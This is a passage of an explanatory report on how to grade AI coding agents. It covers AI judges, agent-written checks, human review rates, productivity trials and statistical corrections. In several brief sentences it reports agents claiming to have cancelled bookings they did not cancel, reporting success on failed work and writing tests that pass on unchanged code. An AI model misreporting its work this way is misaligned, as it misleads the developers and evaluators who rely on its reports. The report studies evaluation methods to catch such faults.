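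The accuracy column overstates the improvement. Between versions 1 and 4, the evaluator picked the best program more often, but its average loss didn't fall, because the loss from a wrong choice rose from about 0.20 to 0.27. The decline at version 5 may also be partly chance. With about 100 tasks, an eight-point difference is well within random variation, and another measure of ranking quality barely changed (0.473 and 0.471). The Qwen Team concludes that too many rules overload the model, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

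The evaluator was less reliable at judging whether a program was good enough. A score of 8 or more was meant to indicate acceptable quality, but programs that reached it averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the tests, even with Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluator. It was still useful for selecting training data. A model trained on 9,139 examples selected with the evaluator scored 23.5 on a project-writing benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number selected at random. A model trained on all 19,050 examples scored 24.8.

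All the comparisons with test scores measure an evaluator by its agreement with a test suite, so an evaluator would score lower for noticing a fault the tests missed. The comparisons can show how well an evaluator predicts test results, but not whether it catches faults that tests miss, which is the main reason to use one.

### Having an agent write the checks

An agent can also write a program that checks the work, so that running the program, rather than a model's opinion, decides the result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system in which a coding agent writes such a check before anybody has attempted the task. The agent sees the task and the starting files but no reference solution. Veritas gives it three kinds of help:

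- A list of what the check will be able to observe, such as the final state of a database.
- A library of rules that particular fields take for granted, for tasks where the check can read the record of an attempt.
- Nine principles for writing checks, such as ignoring details that the task leaves open.

One principle is to make each comparison as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong. For example, the check should look at the type of an error and not its exact wording. The date parser that was rejected because its error message read "There is no such date" would then have passed. Another rule is to trust the database over the conversation, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

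The table shows how well each system agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts, measured by κ, with missing verdicts counted as errors. Every system used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary agent setups |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| TB-Science (command-line tasks) | 0.548 | 0.474 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.465 | 0.387 |

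The headline figure of 0.79 therefore comes from customer-service conversations. Agreement was lower on software tasks, and even those results may be too high because most of the work judged was artificial. On SWE-bench Verified, it consisted of the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one added line removed. An agent's plausible but wrong fix could be harder to catch.

The generated checks mostly erred by being too strict, and on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. More information could make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the writing principles but kept the rest, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, because the agent wrote more requirements and rejected more correct work. Veritas also didn't help every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary Codex setup beat it on all three benchmarks where the researchers could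 compare them.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvalAgent, which writes evaluations for other AI agents, such as a travel assistant, and also decides what to measure. Ordinary coding assistants did this badly. They produced more than 12 measures per agent, many of them operational, such as running time. They sometimes planned a careful rubric but wrote code that counted keywords. EvalAgent's built-in instructions and templates raised the share of evaluations that worked the first time from 17.5% to 65%.

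"Worked" here means the code ran and gave meaningful results on real data. An evaluation could meet this standard and still give wrong verdicts, so the 65% isn't comparable with the agreement figures for Veritas. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations in 79.5% of comparisons, which is evidence that they were more useful, but not that their scores were accurate.

### Running the program and reviewing the code

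AI judges can also supplement tests by covering what the tests leave out. In *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents build or complete 20 software projects, mostly in C++. Tests of the running program count for 80% of the score and code review for 20%. Scripts look for clear violations, such as a forbidden library, and an AI judge looks for subtler ones.

The review found problems that the program's output doesn't show. Some agents used forbidden parts of the standard library or changed templates they had been told to leave alone. Others committed their work locally but never pushed it to the shared repository.

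The code review and execution scores can differ widely. On the harder projects, Gemini CLI scored 94.2 for code review but only 35.5 for execution, so it mostly followed the rules but its programs often didn't work. A judge that only reviewed compliance would have rated it highly despite these failures. The weights also have a drawback, because a program that passes every test by breaking an essential rule loses at most 20 points.

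The researchers compared the AI judge with several human annotators. On whether a submission broke an explicit rule, the judge agreed with the human majority 85.2% of the time (κ = 0.71). That is good enough to make the review informative, but the judge still disagreed with the majority on about one verdict in seven.

### Will better models make better judges?

The best argument for relying on judges is that they improve as models do. A test suite's checks stay fixed, but researchers can give the same rubric to a stronger model. On Peng and colleagues' coding questions, accuracy rises from 61.7 for a small, old model to 89.4 for GPT-5.4, about one point below human accuracy. With the same instructions, the Qwen Team's project evaluator picked the best program in 62.6% of cases using Qwen 3.6 Plus, 67.3% using Qwen 3.7 Plus and 70.4% using Claude Opus 4.7.

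Stronger models can also gather better evidence by operating the program or writing their own tests. A judge doesn't have to be perfect to replace a person. If experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, a judge could be as good as the experts and still often disagree with each of them.

Evaluators can't infer from an average improvement how well a judge will do on a new family of tasks. GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding agents but ranked only fifth for research reports. Even within coding, GLM-5.1 was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at deciding whether the agent had achieved the requested outcome (87.1 against 86.4), though it was nearly nine points worse overall. Among the Qwen Team's four project evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at picking the best program, but the programs it passed had higher average test scores than those passed by Qwen 3.7 Plus.

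The work being judged changes too. *The Verification Horizon* warns that an evaluator calibrated on weak models' work may be unable to tell strong models' results apart. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend validating even leading models in the setting where they'll be used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the judge against human labels that weren't used to tune it, and measuring separately how often it recognises good work and bad work.

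This validation takes less human work than grading everything by hand, but it needs more than a handful of examples. If a judge correctly rejects all 100 faulty pieces of work in a sample, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 3%. People would have to label more faulty work to support a stronger claim, and repeat the labeling for different kinds of tasks.

The current evidence favors the reply for decisions about individual pieces of work. Judges are often good enough to rank models, but the studies that checked single verdicts found error rates that varied greatly with the task. Judges do improve as models become more capable, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from narrow criteria or from agreement with tests.

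A study could settle much of the disagreement by giving several generations of judges the same fixed instructions and testing them on families of tasks that nobody had used to tune them. The judges would have to grade real attempts by agents, including agents trained to score well with those judges. Several experts would grade each attempt without seeing the judges' verdicts. If newer judges made fewer false passes and false fails in every family, and eventually disagreed with the experts no more than the experts disagreed with each other, evaluators could safely validate judges less for each new use. If a judge that matched the experts on bug fixes still needed new instructions for web pages or whole projects, evaluators would have to keep checking it against people for each new use.

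## How much human time does verification take, and what reduces it?

Even when a program passes its tests and an AI judge approves it, somebody usually spends time on it before using it. Say an agent has added reminder emails to the clinic's booking system, and the developer who looks after the system has to decide whether to accept the change. Her work has several parts:

- She reads the change until she understands what it does, for example when a patient cancels just before a reminder is due.
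- She runs it and looks at the emails that arrive.
- She judges whether it fits the project, including whether it uses the system's existing email function and whether colleagues could maintain it.
- She repairs what is wrong, or tells the agent what to repair.
- She answers for it afterwards. If a patient receives somebody else's reminder six months later, she has to find the cause in code she did not write.

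Automatic tests mostly reduce the time she spends running the program, and agents can do much of the repair. How much more time she needs depends on how well she understands the code and the clinic.

### When does delegating a task save time?

Let D be the time the developer would need to do the task herself, I the time she spends instructing the agent, V the time she spends reviewing its work, and E[R] the expected time for repairs. Delegating saves time if

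I + V + E[R] < D.

The agent's own working time doesn't count, as long as she has something else to do meanwhile.

METR's August 2025 review, described earlier, gives rough values for D (78 minutes) and E[R]. METR estimated that an attempt would take 42 minutes to repair on average. The average was 26 minutes for the four attempts that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed.

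| Attempts | Repair | Left for instructing and reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |
| The 4 that passed the tests | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| The 11 that failed | 48 minutes | 30 minutes |

So delegation could have saved time even though none of the attempts was ready to merge, provided that the developer was quick at instructing and reviewing. METR calls its estimates of repair time very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each attempt with the finished human version. A developer who delegates a new task has no such version, so she would probably need longer to find the faults. The estimates also leave out time spent on problems that the code causes after it is accepted. If one accepted change in 20 causes a problem that takes five hours to resolve, that adds 15 minutes to the average change.

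A developer can also throw away bad attempts instead of repairing them. If a share s of attempts is usable as it stands and she does the other tasks by hand, the condition becomes

I + V < sD.

If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and 20 minutes reviewing its work on a task that would take her 78 minutes, the agent saves her time on average only if more than 38% of its attempts are usable. In METR's sample none were, so she would have lost all the time she spent on the agent.

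Running more agents at once doesn't remove the limit set by the developer's own time. If a task that took her 78 minutes without agents now needs 10 minutes of instruction, 15 of review and 26 of repair, she can finish at most 78/51, or about 1.5, times as many tasks as before. This holds even if the agents are free and instantaneous. To finish five times as many, she would have to spend under 16 minutes on each task.

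The condition can also hold for the person who delegates but not for the team. A contributor might spend five minutes on a prompt and submit the result unread, leaving the rest of the work to a maintainer. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are receiving more low-quality AI-driven submissions, which take up core developers' time, and that engineers end up helping co-workers whose vibe-coded software is incomplete.

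### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks of their own choosing, in mature open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The times they reported included time spent on any revisions after another developer had reviewed the pull request, so the trial measured most of what the condition above requires.

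Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People's impressions of how much time an agent saves them are therefore weak evidence, at least in this setting.

According to the study's table of possible causes, which Willison transcribed, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. If that means 9% of the time on tasks where they could use AI, then without this work those tasks would still take about 8% longer than tasks where they couldn't (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). Review and cleanup can therefore account for only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed,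 including the developers' familiarity with their own projects.

These results are for tools now well over a year old. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

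METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI:

- More developers declined to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.
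- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI.
- Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The missing developers and tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was. If the new developers had held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time for that fifth, the overall time saving would be 13% instead of 4%. METR thinks developers were probably getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

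Records of people's ordinary work avoid this problem, but they cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, some of which they might never have done by hand. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and asked an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and expects the true gain to be substantially lower.

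### More pull requests, but not more careful review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through a large increase in AI use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

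The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and with that of colleagues in the same months. The pull requests did not get smaller, so developers had not just split the same work into more pieces.

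The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, these figures imply roughly the following:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
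|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84% of all pull requests, up from about 19%.

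This is evidence that careful review was in short supply, but it doesn't show how many minutes a review takes. In the closest measurement, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew 9% more comments from people, but no more rounds of revision. Much of that time may be waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily work 20% longer. The labelled pull requests could also have involved harder tasks.

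He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change did not rise. Within a week of opening an AI-written pull request, a developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so developers seem to have been busier in general rather than just correcting mistakes. These measures could detect an obvious collapse in quality, but not an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to change next year.

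The study doesn't isolate the effects of review. It estimates AI's effect on output by comparing developers, but its account of review describes trends at a single company that also changed its tools and rules. Review didn't stop the company from reaching its target, since the company let more code through with less human attention. If the company had kept its old standard of comments on 39% of pull requests, and each reviewer had continued to comment on the same number, the total number of pull requests could have grown only 1.5-fold. The number of active developers grew by about that much (3.1/2.09 = 1.48), so output per developer would hardly have risen.

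The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including no limits on developers' spending on AI tools. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether more code leads to more software that people can use. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software published for use.

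| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | about 30% |

News accounts of the study quote different parts of it, so they seem to disagree. Quartz (2026) reported 741% more code and 20% more releases, which are the figures for agents that work alongside the developer. MIT Sloan reported 180% more coding activity (measured in commits) and 30% more releases, which are the totals for all three kinds of tool.

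To explain the decline from one row to the next, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A value below 1 means that the two are hard to exchange. In the standard form of such a model, with human effort fixed and their best-fitting values, multiplying one stage's output by A multiplies the next stage's output by

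(0.75A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this would increase the number of files changed by 54%, and the measured increase was 51%. On this model, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59% unless people also did more.

Human effort in the model includes reviewing, deciding what to build, fitting the parts together and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues infer its importance from how quickly the gains shrink and do not measure how long any of these activities takes. Some of the decline may have other causes. AI tools tend to write longer code for the same function, which inflates the top row. A project that releases a version every month will also have the same number of releases however much each one contains. The study supports the claim that faster coding is not enough to produce software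 proportionately faster, but it does not show how much of the shortfall is due to review.

It also found that the number of new apps in major marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months had not. More verification would not have increased the use of apps that people did not want.

### Pull requests that nobody else reviewed

Outside this company, estimates of how often AI-written code gets human review vary widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Where the study found no trace of AI, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests, and this share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The review rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median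 of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for most of the gap. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from a group called "fleet operators". But the same group's review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests. Part of the difference therefore comes from who these people are and how their teams work, so comparing AI-written code with other code would exaggerate the effect of AI.

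*On Autopilot* (2026) found much less review in open-source projects. Of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI tool had produced together, 79.0% had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. Many open-source projects have only one or two active developers, who may merge their own changes, so a lower review rate than in large organisations is not surprising.

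A merge is evidence of quality only if somebody would have rejected bad work. If half of an agent's pull requests are good, and a reviewer merges 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, then 82% of the merged work is good (0.45/0.55). If the project merges everything unread, the figure is 50%. If 79% of merged pull requests went in unread and such a reviewer checked the other 21%, 57% of the merged work would be good, hardly better than with no review. High merge rates for agents, such as the 61.4% for build code described earlier, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who reviewed the code.

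Even when GitHub shows no review, the person who instructed the agent may have read every line and tried the program before merging it. A pull request closed without merging isn't reliable evidence of bad code either, because 59.9% of the human-and-AI pull requests in that group also had no outside feedback, and whoever opened them may simply have dropped them.

### Smaller changes and better evidence

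Having the agent deliver its work in smaller pieces can reduce review time. The clinic's developer could ask for the email text, the schedule and the handling of patients who have refused email as separate changes. She still has to read all of it, but she can accept one piece while the agent repairs another. If a feature has four parts and each has a 20% chance of a serious fault, the whole feature is free of serious faults only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), but she can accept about four-fifths of the separate parts immediately.

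At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI use increased. AI-written pull requests took 20% longer to review, and a difference remained after the researchers controlled for size, so smaller changes alone may not eliminate it.

A short change can also depend on a lot of other code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) sorted 350 pull requests by where a reviewer would find evidence of a problem. The paper gives two differing breakdowns, but in both, about a third or more required looking beyond the changed lines, at the rest of the file or at other files. Splitting a feature into too many small changes could make this worse, because a fault in how two pieces work together may not be visible in either.

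An agent can also supply evidence with its code. With the reminder feature, it could attach the emails that the program produces for a dozen sample patients, including one who has cancelled and one with three appointments on the same day. The developer can look through these in two minutes, while setting up the cases herself might take 20. She may also notice something she had not thought to ask for, such as combining the emails for the three appointments into one.

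This works only if the evidence is much quicker to check than to produce and hard for the agent to fake. A written summary is easy to fake, since agents in the benchmark of large projects described earlier often reported success on work that failed. Tests that the agent wrote can also mislead, like the ones mentioned earlier that passed even on the old, slow code. The project's own automatic system can guard against this by running each new test on the old and new code and showing the developer the results. She would spend less time running the software, but she would still have to understand the change and decide whether it belongs in the project.

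### Can AI reviewers take over some of the work?

Kumar's benchmark tests whether AI reviewers find the same problems as human reviewers. It uses pull requests from 65 active open-source projects, along with the comments from the original human reviews. Eight leading models from early 2026 received a description of each change and the changed lines, and an AI judge compared their comments with the human ones. The models found 15% to 31% of the problems the human reviewers had raised.

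All eight models did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code and the tests to the prompts. He attributes this to the models' attention being divided among too much information. But the longest prompts had only about 500 tokens more than the shortest, which is little for models that can read whole files, so the way the prompts presented the information may have mattered more than the amount.

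The benchmark probably underestimates AI reviewers in some ways. A model gets no credit for finding a real fault that the human reviewers missed. The models also worked from a fixed prompt and could not explore the repository or run the program, as an agent can. AI reviewers found serious bugs in Sumner's rewrite of Bun, and newer models may do better than those Kumar tested.

Even so, an AI review that finds 31% of the problems is not enough to approve a change. If a pull request has three problems and the reviewer has an independent 31% chance of finding each, it will find all three about 3% of the time. The review can still save time, because the agent can fix the problems it finds before a person starts reading. This reduces expected repair time more than human review time, since the person still has to look for everything else. Each false alarm also takes time, and at He and colleagues'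 company, review programs wrote about half of all comments.

A person may also read less carefully after an AI reviewer has approved the code. Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of faults and an AI reviewer finds 31%. If they find faults independently, the two together catch 72%. If the person relaxes and finds only 50%, they still catch 66% together. But if the person's rate drops below 42%, the two together catch fewer faults than the person did alone.

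The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company could reflect such deference, and He and colleagues cite automation researchers who warn of it when people can't keep up with what they supervise. But the reviewers may have had too little time, or have known from experience which changes were safe. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving reviewers code with known faults, some of which the AI reviewer misses, and showing the AI's comments to only half of the reviewers. If those who see the comments find fewer of the faults that the AI missed, even with plenty of time, the comments are making people less careful.

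### Matching review to risk

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many pull requests people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which ones may go in without human review. A simple rule for that decision compares the cost of a review with the harm it can prevent. Let f be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, c the chance that a reviewer would catch it, and L the time the fault would cost later. A review that takes time V is worthwhile if

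fcL > V.

A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change to the clinic's system and catches 60% of faults will save much more time on some changes than on others. A change to the colours of the booking page has a 10% chance of a fault that would take 30 minutes to fix, so the 20-minute review saves less than two minutes on average. A change to the rules about who can see a patient's appointments has only a 5% chance of a fault, but a leak of medical data could easily take the clinic 100 hours to deal with. Reviewing that change saves three hours on average, so the developer could justify asking a second person to review it too.

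The rule depends on recognising risky changes before anyone has read them carefully. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk. Adding the department's name to the reminder email takes one line and looks harmless, but it would tell anyone who shares the patient's inbox that the patient has an appointment in oncology. Rules based on which part of the system a change touches would catch some of these cases, for example by requiring a person to review any change to code that sends out patients' data.

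The rule also leaves out a benefit that review has even when it finds no faults. Reviewers learn how the code works, so more than one person can repair it later. When an agent wrote a change and nobody read it, the developer responsible for it six months later has to start by doing the reading the team skipped, probably while patients wait for the system to work again.

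## How should automatic and human grading be combined?

When an agent adds reminder emails to a clinic's booking system, a program can confirm that nobody who has cancelled receives one. An AI judge can use a rubric to grade the wording of the emails. Only the clinic's staff can say whether the feature suits the way they work. Evaluators of general-purpose agents have to divide the grading like this for every task, then combine the results into meaningful figures.

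### Dividing the work by kind of task

The table gives a reasonable division for the five kinds of task described earlier.

| Task | A program checks | A rubric covers | A person | Report separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with known outputs | Outputs for many inputs | Usually nothing | Confirms the expected answers once | Pass rate |
| Program with a numerical score | The rules and the score | Usually nothing | Inspects the best solutions for loopholes | Score, invalid solutions |
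| Bug fix | The repair and the rest of the software | Readability, project conventions | Reviews a random sample as a maintainer would | Test passes, acceptances |
| Feature or web page | Buttons, forms and saved data | Layout, clarity, match with the design | Tries a sample as a user would | Working functions, rubric score, user verdicts |
| Whole project | Every written requirement | Structure, documentation | Uses the product and decides whether to accept it | Acceptances, corrections, human time |

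For the first two kinds, people do most of their work before the evaluation starts, and additional attempts add little to it. For the last two, someone has to look at what each agent built. Running the programs first and skipping the detailed grading of pages that don't load saves time. But people should still examine a random sample of the failed work, or they will never find the false fails.

Reporting the figures separately lets readers apply their own priorities. A maintainer may care most about the acceptance rate, ideally compared with the rate for human patches, as in METR's study. Someone who wants a tool for a single afternoon may care only whether its functions work.

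An average over all five kinds also depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of functions, 90% of numerical problems, 70% of bug fixes, 50% of features and 20% of whole projects. With equal numbers of each, it scores 65%. For a user whose requests are 5% functions, 5% numerical problems, 20% bug fixes, 30% features and 40% whole projects, the same agent succeeds about 46% of the time. If the evaluator publishes all five results, users can work out the average for their own requests.

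### Tasks that never enter a benchmark

Even accurate grades can give a misleading average if the benchmark leaves out tasks that are hard to grade, either because their goals are unclear or because checking the results takes a long time. Benchmark builders tend to drop both kinds. Agents probably do worse on these tasks than on the ones that remain, because agents have more trouble checking their work on them and developers have more trouble using them in training.

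The bias may grow with the length of the task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easily checked tasks and 40% of hard-to-check tasks, whatever their length. If 20% of one-hour tasks are hard to check, its true success rate on one-hour tasks is 72%. If 70% of week-long tasks are hard to check, its true rate on those is 52%. A benchmark with only easily checked tasks would report 80% for both, so the agent would seem to handle long projects as well as short ones. A time horizon calculated from such a benchmark would be too long.

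These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the difference well. Agents seem to score lower on tasks that people grade by hand, but those tasks may be harder, or the graders may apply a higher standard than a test would.

An evaluator can reduce the bias by collecting tasks from work that an engineer has just finished. Grading is usually expensive because the grader has to learn what the task involved, and this engineer already knows. The procedure has five steps:

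1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the repository and writes down roughly what the work should achieve.
2. She does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. A language model expands her note into a specification that an agent can follow, and drafts criteria for an AI judge. She checks both.
4. An agent starts from the saved copy and attempts the task.
5. The AI judge grades the result, or the engineer does so by asking whether she could have used it in place of her own work.

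A sensible limit is to spend no more total time grading a task than the engineer spent doing it. If each grade takes 5% of the original time, that allows about 20 grades. The clinic's developer could spend an hour grading each of 20 agents on a feature that took her 20 hours. If the AI judge is reliable for that task, grading further attempts would take almost none of her time.

Models are also unlikely to have seen the solutions to new tasks from private repositories. OpenAI concluded from its audit of SWE-bench Verified that it should invest in privately written tasks. It says that grading whole solutions with trained reviewers is resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

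One weakness of the procedure is that the full specification is written with hindsight. If the developer discovered halfway through that some patients would get three emails in one day, the specification will probably mention it, so the agent no longer has to notice the problem. This makes the grading fairer but removes part of the difficulty. The evaluator could run agents on both the original note and the full specification, and report the results separately. The developer may also favour a solution that resembles her own. A colleague who doesn't know which version is hers could compare the two, but would need longer.

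Some work will still be missing from the evaluation, such as exploratory research or writing a strategy, because even the person who did it may struggle to judge whether another version is as good. An evaluator can include some of this work indirectly by setting a large project with a clear final goal that the agent can reach only if it chooses its priorities well. Such projects are expensive to run and grade.

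### Correcting automatic scores with a human sample

People can grade a sample of results to estimate how far off an automatic check is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for any measurement that combines a small set of reliable results with machine predictions. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone) reports that recent methods for evaluating AI models use it to correct the bias of AI judges.

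Suppose an automatic check grades an agent's work on N tasks. On n other tasks, chosen at random from the same collection, both the check and a person grade the work. Each grade is 1 for acceptable work and 0 for the rest. The estimated share of work that people would accept is then

(average automatic grade on the N tasks) + (average human grade minus automatic grade on the n tasks).

The first average includes the check's bias, and the second measures that bias so that adding it removes the error. If V(a) is the variance of the automatic grades and V(d) the variance of the differences, the standard error of the estimate is

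√(V(a)/N + V(d)/n).

Suppose an automatic check grades 500 tasks and passes 60% of them. People grade another 100 tasks, and the check passes 60% of those too. People accept 50 of the 100, and all 10 disagreements are false passes by the check. The estimated pass rate is 60% − 10% = 50%. The automatic grades have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The human grade minus the automatic grade is −1 in 10 cases and 0 in the other 90, so the variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.24/500 + 0.09/100), or 3.7 percentage points. The 100 human grades alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, and it would take about 180 of them to reach 3.7.

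Automatic grades help much less if the check is poor, and can even make the estimate less precise than human grades alone. Suppose people accept only 30 of the 100, with 31 false passes and one false fail. The variance of the differences between automatic and human grades is then 0.32 − 0.30² = 0.23, which is more than the variance of the human grades (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). The standard error is 5.3 points with the 500 automatic grades included, compared with 4.6 for the human grades alone.

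Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the automatic grades a weight, λ. For a simple average, the estimate becomes

Human and automatic grades can be combined into one estimate: (average human grade on the n tasks) + λ × (average automatic grade on the N tasks − average automatic grade on the n tasks). Here, the n tasks have both human and automatic grades, the N tasks have automatic grades, and λ sets how much weight the automatic grades get.

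The last part corrects for luck in choosing the sample. If the 100 tasks happened to be easier than the 500, the check would pass a larger share of them, and the formula would lower the estimate. The formula matches the original method when λ = 1 and ignores the automatic grades when λ = 0. The best values of λ in the two examples are about 0.69 and 0.38.

| | People accept 50% | People accept 30% |
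|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 100 tasks | 10 false passes | 31 false passes, 1 false fail |
| Standard error, human grades alone | 5.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Standard error, simple correction | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Standard error, best weight | 3.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Human grades needed alone for the same precision | 225 | 125 |

With the best weight, even the poor check is worth 25 extra human grades. But the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same small human sample, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* examines how *PPI++* performs with limited data, including its claim that it never does worse than ignoring the AI's labels. With 100 human grades, the added error should be small, but with ten it could outweigh the gain from a poor check.

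Grading more tasks automatically reduces the error only up to a point. In the first example, grading 5,000 tasks automatically instead of 500 would lower the standard error of the simple correction from 3.7 to 3.1 points, but no number of tasks could lower it below 3.0, because the error from the 100 human-graded tasks would remain. To get below 3.0, the evaluator has to improve the automatic check or have people grade more tasks.

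The method makes no assumptions about how the automatic check works, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its confidence intervals are valid even when the check is bad. But it does depend on how the evaluator uses it:

- The human sample has to be random. If people grade only work that looks suspicious, as in OpenAI's audit of the tasks its model kept failing, they will find too many errors and the correction will be too large.
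- Each agent needs its own human sample, because a check may be fair to one agent and lenient to another.
- The human grades have to measure the right thing. If the reviewers are unusually strict, the corrected estimate will be as strict as they are.

The correction also can't repair the sampling bias described above, because it improves the grades for tasks in the collection but provides no information about tasks the evaluator left out.

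### The Remote Labor Index

Some evaluators have people grade everything. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, nearly all of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications, so most are not programming tasks. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and graders compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

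Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Graders therefore give one overall verdict with a written explanation. They hold the agent's work to the same standard as the professional's, so they don't penalize the agent for omitting a minor feature that the professional's version also lacks.

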